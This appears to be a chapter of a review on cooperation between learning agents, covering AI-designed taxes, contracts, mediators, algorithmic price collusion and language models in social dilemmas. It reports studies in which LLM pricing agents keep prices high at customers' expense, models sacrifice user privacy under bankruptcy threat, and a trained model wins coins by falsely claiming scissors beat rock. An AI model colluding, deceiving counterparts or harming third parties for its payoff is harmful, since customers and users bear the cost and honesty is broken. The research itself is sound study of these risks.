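Part of the fall from 16% to 12% may come from a fairer comparison. In 2020, the researchers estimated the elasticity from the workers' incomes and tax rates. For the later version, they tried many values in the Saez formula and kept the one that produced the most welfare, which was about 3. The usual statistical estimate was 0.87.

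Saez's analysis assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect the others. Zheng and colleagues also tested a simpler economy where this is true, with 100 workers who each choose once how much to work. The planner learned almost the same rates there as Saez's formula gives. The assumption fails when workers trade. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins was raised, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither earned enough to pay that rate.

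US rates rise with income, while the Saez rates mostly fell with income in this economy. The learned rates were, on average, highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets just below and above. Under the learned policy, transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46% larger than under the other systems, and the low-skilled workers also earned 9% more from trade.

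The researchers say they cannot intuitively explain these schedules. Repeated runs in the same economy produced similar rates, so the pattern is not random. But the rates changed considerably when the map, the number of workers or the target changed, so a schedule learned in one economy is a poor guide to another. The learned taxes had the highest average welfare in all six economies the researchers tested, although in one the lead over US rates on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

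### How workers avoided tax

Workers could not hide income, but the most skilled learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax when rates were lower at the top.

Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 150 coins a worker earns in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker that earns 150 in each of two years pays 75 each year, or 150 in total. If it earns 300 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 75 + 15, or 90. If the two rates are swapped, the worker pays 30 in total on steady earnings and 90 on bunched earnings. This explains why Zheng and colleagues saw workers bunch their earnings under the learned and Saez taxes but not under US rates.

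The learned taxes lost more revenue as this avoidance increased, but still collected more than the other systems. The planner had trained against workers that were already avoiding tax, so it set rates that accounted for their behaviour. A government that took its rates from a model without avoidance would probably collect less than it expected.

### Who decides what counts as welfare

Someone has to choose the target that the planner learns to reach. Zheng and colleagues say their method works with any target, and they want future simulations to reflect the values of different parts of society. The choice can matter in practice, since their two targets led to similar tax rates with four workers but different rates with ten.

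Multiplying equality by productivity also sets how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. If equality doubles and productivity halves, the score stays the same. The 47% rise in equality reported in 2020 would therefore have outweighed any loss of productivity up to 32%. Someone who cared less about equality might multiply productivity by the fourth root of the equality score instead. The same result would then score 2% lower than having no tax, although a planner trained on that target would choose different rates.

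The weighted sum can also fall when one worker gains coins and nobody loses any. Suppose one worker has 10 coins and another has 100. If we ignore labour, welfare is 9.7. If the richer worker's coins increase to 1,000 and the poorer worker's stay at 10, the richer worker's weight shrinks so much that welfare falls to 8.9. The published formula therefore fails the efficiency requirement that Siddique and colleagues set out.

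Both targets include only the workers. The coins for each house come from an outside market that the simulation does not model, so neither target would reflect the harm to buyers if a tax made houses scarcer or worse.

### Whether the results apply to people

The simulated workers all value money and leisure in the same way, and they have millions of steps to learn how to respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues defend rational workers as a useful benchmark because people face tax decisions repeatedly and have a lot at stake. They say their results are not ready for use in real policy, and they warn that someone could use a larger version to increase inequality and avoid responsibility by citing the AI system's recommendation.

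In 2020, the researchers tested one learned tax schedule on people. Participants recruited online in the US played in groups of four for real money, with bonuses that depended on their utility. They played a simpler version of the game, with no trading, in which only building required labour. The researchers also cut the income limits of the tax brackets to a third of their original values because people earned less than the trained workers.

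With human participants, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, whereas it had clearly beaten them with simulated workers. It did produce a higher weighted sum of utilities than all three alternatives. Unlike the trained workers, some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone, which lowered output. Results also varied widely between sessions. The experiment is encouraging for the schedule, but it shows that the simulated workers leave out much of how people behave.

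In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of economic rules designed by machine learning, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that such results are only as valid as the model behind them. (David Parkes is an author of both the review and the AI Economist.) They also describe a successor to the AI Economist that modelled the Covid-19 pandemic and recommended a policy predicted to limit deaths without a large loss of jobs. That prediction also depends on how well the model represents the disease and the economy.

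### Language models as workers and planner

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make the workers more varied. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play both the planner and 100 workers. Each worker had a wage drawn from US census data and a short biography. One biography described an entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose how many hours a week to work. In one version of the simulation, workers dissatisfied with their taxes also lost utility.

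The language model received no further training. It adjusted the workers' hours or the tax rates using earlier choices and their results, which were included in its prompts. The planner could change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points a year. Its objective was again a sum of utilities with more weight on low earners.

The experiments support having the planner wait for workers to adapt. After a tax change, workers took about 120 steps to settle. When the planner changed the rates sooner, welfare ended further below the best achievable level.

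| Steps in a tax year | Share of the best achievable welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 65% |
| 64 | 85% |
| 128 | 90% |
| 256 | 90% |

The comparison with the Saez formula is less clear. The paper's abstract reports higher welfare than under the formula, but its introduction describes the two as similar. Karten and colleagues also calculated the Saez rates only once, from an estimated elasticity. Zheng and colleagues found that such an estimate can make the formula perform much worse than it otherwise could.

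In another version, workers read platforms from the planner and a challenger each year, then voted on whether to replace the planner. According to the paper, voting raised welfare further. It also gave workers some influence over the rates, although the researchers still measured success by a welfare formula they chose.

Census data make the range of wages realistic, but they do not show how a real teacher or entrepreneur would change their working hours after a tax rise. The language model generates those responses, so they need testing against people's actual behaviour.

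### Contracts between agents

Agents can also change the rules without a planner. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. It can target a single action, such as defecting or cleaning the river, instead of sharing out all rewards.

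Their example is the prisoner's dilemma used here, with 4 subtracted from every payoff. Under the contract, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. With the original payoffs, this gives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1, the original gain from defecting, would make cooperating the better choice. Both agents have a reason to sign, because each expects 3 with the contract and 2 without it.

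Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe everything and write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats maximises the collective return. In Clean Up, where the other agents could pay a cleaner for each piece of waste it removed, groups trained with their method collected at least as much reward as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

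The theorem does not ensure a fair division, because the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1. It would then get 4, and the other agent would get 2, the same as without a contract. The total rises from 4 to 6, but the minimum return stays at 2 and the two-agent equality score falls from 1 to 0.67. Limiting the size of transfers can make the result fairer, but may also rule out the contract that produces the highest total. Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably solve the problem either, because the highest total is then no longer guaranteed.

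### Mediators

A mediator can support cooperation without payments. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, a mediator chooses the move for every player that delegates to it, and its choice can depend on how many do. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. When the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and acting alone earns at most 2. When the other agent acts alone, delegating earns the same as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by acting alone.

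A mediator that learns its policy needs an objective, as a planner does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) includes a comparison with a mediator trained to maximise the sum of all agents' returns. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) instead trains a mediator to maximise the lowest return among the agents. This mediator only decides which agent leads each round, so it has less power over moves, but the agents cannot refuse its choice.

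In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower copies the leader. If the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader defects, it gets 3 and the follower gets −2. Over four rounds, two agents that take turns leading and always cooperate earn 6 each. The mediator encourages this by taking past rewards into account when it chooses the next leader, so an agent that defects risks losing the lead.

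That threat doesn't deter defection in the last round, where a single defection would cut the other agent's return from 6 to 3. So the mediator also threatens to transfer reward between the agents at the end. With both threats, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi found that the minimum return came close to its highest possible value in the prisoner's dilemma and reached it in a version of Chicken. Without the final transfer, agents sometimes defected at the end.

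## Pricing agents whose cooperation costs their customers

Competing sellers may not need a contract or a mediator to keep prices high at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained independent Q-learners to set prices, each for its own profit and with no way to communicate. The learners' prices settled well above the competitive level.

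### The market and its benchmarks

Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. In each period they set prices at the same moment, and each customer buys one unit from one of them or buys nothing. Firm 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, 2 is the quality of both products, and the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The number μ, which is 0.25 in the main experiment, sets how much customers' tastes differ. When it is small, a slightly lower price attracts many customers. The firm's reward is its profit, (p₁ − 1)q₁.

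At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.93, their combined profit is as high as possible. Both firms would rather be at the monopoly price, but each would gain by undercutting the other there, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues place the learners' average profit between these benchmarks:

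profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Customers appear in this model only as demand. To include their side, we need consumer surplus, which is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates it for this kind of demand as

consumer surplus = μ ln[e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

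The next table applies these formulas to 100 customers when both firms charge the same price. The middle column uses 1.78, a price the trained learners often settled on.

| | Competitive price (1.47) | Learned price (1.78) | Monopoly price (1.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 94.3 | 82.8 | 73.0 |
| Profit of each firm | 22.3 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Combined profit | 44.6 | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| Consumer surplus | 71.5 | 44.0 | 32.7 |
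| Combined profit plus consumer surplus | 116.1 | 108.6 | 100.2 |
| Profit gain | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

Raising prices from 1.47 to 1.78 increases combined profit by 20.0 and lowers consumer surplus by 27.5. Most of the customers' loss goes to the firms, because customers who still buy pay more. The other 7.5 is lost because 11 or 12 customers stop buying a product that is worth at least 1.47 to them and costs 1 to make.

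### What the learners did

Each learner chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. It began by choosing at random and explored less as training went on. A run ended when neither learner's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

In the main experiment, the average profit gain over 1,000 runs was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

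Calvano and colleagues also trained learners that had no memory of past prices and learners that gave little weight to future profits. A firm without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, and the threat of punishment cannot deter a firm that ignores future profits. The profit gain was small in both cases, for example 16% at a discount factor of 0.35.

They then tested the trained policies by forcing one firm to undercut for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period, before letting both learned policies take over again. The other firm responded by cutting its own price. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that undercut earned less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

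Under the demand formula, if both firms charge 1.78, a firm's best one-period cut is to about 1.6, which raises its profit from 32.3 to 35.5. In the period after a cut from 1.78, both firms charged about 1.54 on average. Each earns only 25.0 at that price, so a single period of price war costs the firm more than twice what it gained from the cut.

### Punishment, or a failure to learn

Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Prices can also stay high because the learners never discover that undercutting would be profitable. Customers lose the same amount either way, but the distinction matters to regulators because a violation of competition law generally requires an agreement, and mutual threats look more like an agreement than a shared failure to learn does.

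Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted learners reach competitive prices if, after each period, they also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge. This suggested that high prices resulted from the learners' failure to evaluate those other prices. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, a reply by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, attributed the difference to how the algorithms explore and maintained that learners that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. A later reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), accepted that learners sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible, and examined which kinds of exploration cause this.

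In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners. The forced price cut had the same effect as before and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched learning off and tested the same policies further.

When they forced one firm to raise its price, the other firm again responded with a cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. This doesn't rule out a punishment rule, which may react to any departure from the usual prices. But in 914 pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led back to the same long-run prices or cycle. For these pairs, the recovery after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate return to cooperation.

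Their most damaging result came from calculating the most profitable reply to each learner's fixed policy, allowing for how that policy would react. That reply earned 17.5% more on average than the policy the other learner had found. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. The learners' reactions made a brief price cut unprofitable, but a longer plan of undercutting would have been profitable, and the learners had never found one.

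Calvano and colleagues had reported that both learners played a best reply in about half of the runs, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible, because they read the earlier calculation as covering only single price changes, not plans to deviate repeatedly. Calvano and colleagues also observed that after a small forced price cut, both firms dropped their prices even further, and considered this hard to explain as a mechanical return to the earlier prices. But a forced price rise also leads to a drop, which weakens that argument.

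The best evidence for the original interpretation is still that profit gains nearly disappear when learners lack memory or patience, which the 2026 tests do not explain. The correct interpretation may also vary between cases. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without any punishment, and others under which they punish a price cut much as a grim trigger strategy would, by abandoning cooperation for good.

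### Whether learners would have enough time

With mid-range settings, training took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria only over timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective.

Calvano and colleagues answer that profits begin to rise long before training ends, and that firms could train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. To test the second idea, they matched trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

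It does not recover when learning is switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices instead of profits, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Pairing agents with new rivals lowered the average price from 0.67 to 0.13. If both firms charge the same price, 0.13 corresponds to a profit gain of about 22%, so the results of the two experiments are close, and in both little carries over to a new rival.

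The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

### Other learning algorithms

Results vary considerably with the algorithm and the market. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Q-learners that took turns setting prices reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they moved towards price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

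In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. The two firms sold identical products, so the cheaper one got all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices. One of the seven algorithms, PPO, is a widely used deep reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network instead of filling in a table. It moved towards competitive prices both here and when the products differed.

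The clearest exception was UCB, which tries the price with the highest optimistic estimate and never chooses at random. Two UCB learners kept prices near the maximum. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a similar finding by Douglas and colleagues in a simpler game, where UCB learners always cooperated and learners that explored at random never did. The likely reason is that two identical learners without randomness make the same moves at the same time, which can keep prices high without any threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a pair would see only the rewards of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and would never find out that one-sided defection earns 4.

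The evidence on collusion by deep reinforcement learning algorithms in general is still mixed. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the field has no consensus on whether algorithmic collusion exists.

### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no training in the market before setting prices, so the objection about training time does not apply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. It was told to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in the prompt suggested cooperating with the other firm.

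Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Agents earned close to monopoly profits when their prompt repeated that they should protect profitability. They charged less when the prompt instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, but their prices were still above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether worry about price wars kept prices up. They rewound runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is more direct evidence than the agents' explanations alone, because changing the notes changed the price.

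In most of these studies, every firm uses the same model. Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers in markets of four firms. In some markets all four firms used the same model, and in others the firms used a mix of models. Lee ran each setup 20 times for 200 periods. The next table scales some of the results to a market of 100 customers.

| Models setting the four prices | Combined profit | Consumer surplus | Sum |
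|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 32.6 | 102.0 | 134.6 |
| One of each model | 33.5 | 97.8 | 131.3 |
| Four DeepSeek | 43.9 | 86.1 | 130.0 |
| Four Claude | 70.6 | 49.9 | 120.5 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 80.4 | 36.0 | 116.4 |
| Four Gemini | 67.3 | 23.5 | 90.8 |
| Four GPT | 25.5 | 29.0 | 54.5 |

Firms in the Gemini group earned far more profit than those in the DeepSeek group, but their customers did worse than they would have under a monopoly, mainly because four of the 20 runs got stuck at a price of 3, where few people buy. In the GPT group, prices mostly drifted so high that firms and customers both lost, which shows that low profits do not prove competition.

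Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms had the highest profits of any combination (76.4), while markets with one of each model came close to the competitive outcome. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept prices high and DeepSeek charged slightly less, so DeepSeek earned more. The models were small, and Lee does not expect the ranking to last.

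The way a firm uses a model also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full price history and chose a price every period could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that received a summary every 25 periods, and replied with a probability for each price, moved towards competition when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

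### Evidence from real markets

Lee summarises several field studies. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Better demand forecasts should have helped a single adopter as well, so the software probably changed how the stations competed. Musolff found pricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with sellers colluding without an agreement. Brown and MacKay found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing software. This would not require any algorithm to have learned to cooperate.

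Fish and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms. The adopters may have differed from the other firms to begin with, and none of these studies shows what the algorithms had learned. The field evidence therefore supports concern about higher prices more strongly than it supports any particular explanation for them.

### Whose returns enter the measure

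As with the two shops described at the start, the rise from the competitive price to 1.78 counts as a success if we measure only the firms. The collective return, the minimum return and Nash welfare all go up, and the equality score stays at 1.

A moral reward that leaves out the customers can make matters worse. If each firm trained on its own profit plus the other's, as the utilitarian agents did, both would aim for the monopoly price. A rule against defecting on a partner that just cooperated would discourage the price cuts that benefit customers.

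If we add consumer surplus to the total, the price rise to 1.78 lowers it from 116.1 to 108.6. But the total is then highest, at 117.6, when the price is 1, where the firms only cover the cost of each unit and earn no profit. A designer who wants the firms to stay in business needs a further condition, such as a minimum profit.

Including the customers in the total also reveals the harm to them only if higher prices drive some of them away. If all 100 customers would buy at either price, raising the price from 1.47 to 1.78 would transfer 31 from them to the firms and leave the total unchanged. To detect that harm, an observer has to report consumer surplus separately or give it more weight than profit.

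## Language models trained on their own payoff

GPT-4 kept prices high without any training in the market, so its behaviour came from its earlier training and its prompt. A developer can also train a language model further on a particular game, rewarding it for its own results, as researchers do with Q-learners. We need to know how language models play without that training to judge what it changes.

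### Models with no training on the game

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine language models of that time in MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the choice that pays better is also morally wrong. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, each in a neutral version and in three business settings:

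- In Contractual Reporting, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- In Privacy Protection, two rival AI companies can violate users' privacy or fail to pay for its protection.
- In Green Production, two companies sell a household cleaner as environmentally safe and can save money by making it harmful.

The prompts set no explicit goal. The opponent was a script that either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the set-ups, a company went bankrupt if it earned less than 20 in any month. The table gives the share of cooperative choices for six of the models. For the public goods game, cooperation is measured as the share of money a model contributed.

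| Model | Neutral version | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings, but none did so consistently. The threat of bankruptcy could sharply change a model's behaviour. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected users' privacy in every round against a cooperative rival, but in only 2% of rounds when it could go bankrupt.

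For most models, cooperation was highest in Contractual Reporting, where cheating harms only the partner, and lowest in Privacy Protection, where cheating harms users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat a business partner better than a competitor. If so, the relationship between the players affected cooperation more than who was harmed.

MoralSim also gives each model a payoff score, which is easy to misread. In each round, the score is

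payoff score = (payoff − worst available payoff) / (best available payoff − worst available payoff)

The best and worst payoffs are those the agent could have had against the move its opponent made. Suppose the two AI companies compete for 88 customers. If both respect privacy, they get 44 each. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other 22. If both violate it, a scandal shrinks the market and they get 30 each. When its opponent respects privacy, a company can get 66 or 44, so respecting it scores 0. When its opponent violates privacy, a company can get 30 or 22, so violating it scores 1. Two companies that violate privacy therefore both get the maximum score, even though each has 14 fewer customers than if both had respected it and scored 0.

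Cooperating lowers this score by construction, and each model's payoff score and share of moral choices add up to about 100%. The low scores of the more moral models are therefore not separate evidence that acting morally lowers payoff. The scripted opponents never reward cooperation or punish defection, so the results also cannot show whether acting morally raises payoff in the long run.

In the moral-setting prompts for the public goods game, the players divide the pool equally without first multiplying it, so the multiplier k is 1. Each unit a player contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 0.5, which leaves the collective return unchanged. The reason to contribute is the contract, the users' privacy or the environment, which the payoffs don't include. The public civility game had the same structure.

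### Newer models

Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether newer models cooperate, largely because they test different things. *CoopEval* told six models to maximise their own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games.

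The same models cooperated much more when the rules gave them a selfish reason to. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, they averaged 0.07 in the plain games, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. Seeing a new partner's record in earlier games helped much less (0.23 to 0.32). The models mostly cited their own gain as the reason for cooperating.

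Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed sharply between generations, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

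The last round of a ten-round game helps to show whether a model cooperates strategically or out of habit, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Affonso reads this as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

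*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) supports the more optimistic view. It reports a bias towards cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Some evidence suggests that general-purpose training already makes cooperation more fragile. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after pre-training on text, after learning from demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point after pre-training, 8 points after demonstrations and 11 points after the final training.

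In a three-player game where each player can give up some of its own reward to benefit the others, with 40 rounds visible, the pre-trained models gave about 54% of the time and the fully trained ones about 10%. The pre-trained models' rate hardly changed when giving became less worthwhile, so it may reflect near-random choice more than willingness to cooperate. The fully trained models' rate is harder to attribute to near-random choice.

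### Training each model on its own reward

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models directly on the payoffs of three two-player games of ten rounds each.

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma paid 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not just recall a textbook answer.
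- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send one message and then propose how many coins to take. Both see the true hands and proposals before the next round.

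If the two proposals in Trust-and-Split add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to what they asked for:

coins received = 10 × own proposal / max(10, own proposal + other's proposal)

Asking for more therefore never gets a player fewer coins in that round, whatever the other does.

The training method is a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model plays the same game several times, with the same random hands or values, and the method compares the results:

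advantage = return in this game − average return in the other games

A positive advantage leads the update to make the model's words and choices in that game more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The actual calculation does this from each round onwards. Each model played against a copy of itself, but the update for each player counted only that player's reward, so self-play did not give the two players a common interest and they were in effect independent learners.

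All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with more than the payoff for mutual defection and fell to that payoff during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including items the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all ten coins.

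These models lost whatever cooperative habits they had from earlier training. Nobody had told them to exploit anyone, and their reward did not include the other player's payoff.

### A large loss for a small gain

We can work out what greed costs in Trust-and-Split from the rules. Suppose a cooperator takes all ten coins when it has the winning hand and none when it has the losing hand, while a greedy player always asks for ten. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so the average rewards per round are:

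| | Other cooperates | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Player is greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a very small temptation to defect. Acting greedily raises a player's own reward by 2.5, whatever its partner does, and lowers its partner's by 25. An agent that put a weight w of just over 0.1 on its partner's reward would do best to cooperate.

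Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, the utilitarian reward from the tabular experiments. Pairs of these models earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum, compared with 27.5 each for pairs trained on their own reward. But when a model trained on the summed reward played one trained on its own reward, the first earned 17.5 and the second earned 50.6.

The exploiter thus earned only 0.7 more than it would have from mutual cooperation, while its victim earned 32.4 less, a loss of about two thirds. The victim also earned less than the 25 in the table, which suggests that it sometimes gave away coins when it had the winning hand. As in the original prisoner's dilemma, the measures rank the mixed and greedy pairs differently. The mixed pair's total of 68.1 is higher than the greedy pair's 55, but its minimum of 17.5 is lower than the greedy pair's 27.5.

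Training on the sum sets w to 1, ten times the value cooperation requires. But as in the tabular games, the extra weight offers no protection.

Larger models with no training on the game were vulnerable too. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. One of its tactics was to claim falsely that scissors beat rock, so it had the winning hand and should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. The same tactic worked on GPT-5 Nano in a single run. Both opponents were set to low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when they reason for longer.

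### Learning with the other learner in mind

Other agents can exploit an unconditional cooperator, and two greedy players get much less reward than they could by cooperating. Tit-for-tat avoids both problems, and a patient, self-interested agent does best by cooperating with it. Self-interested learners have difficulty discovering a similar strategy. An ordinary learner optimizes its actions against the other agent's current behavior and ignores how those actions affect what the other agent will learn.

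Foerster and colleagues addressed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the change in θ₂ that would raise V₂ fastest)

Here η is the other agent's learning rate, and Δθ₂ is its next learning step. This step depends on θ₁ because what the other agent learns depends on how the LOLA agent treats it. The LOLA agent accounts for this dependence when it calculates its own update. For example, if it answers defection with defection, the other agent's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits the LOLA agent.

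Researchers call this approach opponent shaping. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat without a moral reward. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), this showed that self-interested agents with a suitable learning rule can reach the socially best outcome in that game.

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models with billions of parameters.

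### Advantage Alignment, term by term

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to get a similar effect with much less computation. The method assumes that an agent's partner tries to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose an action when it expects a higher return from it. The agent can then influence its partner by changing what the partner's actions lead to.

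Let Aₜ be the agent's own advantage at step t, which is how much better things went for it than expected, and let Bₜ be its partner's advantage at the same step. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

credit for the action at step t = Aₜ + wₜBₜ

wₜ = βγ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …)

The part in brackets sums the agent's own past advantages, giving more weight to recent ones. The discount factor γ sets how quickly the weight falls with age, and β sets the strength of the whole term. When β = 0, this reduces to ordinary training.

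Written this way, the credit looks like the reward own + w × other, except that w depends on how well the agent has done.

| The agent's recent results | The action helps the partner | The action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

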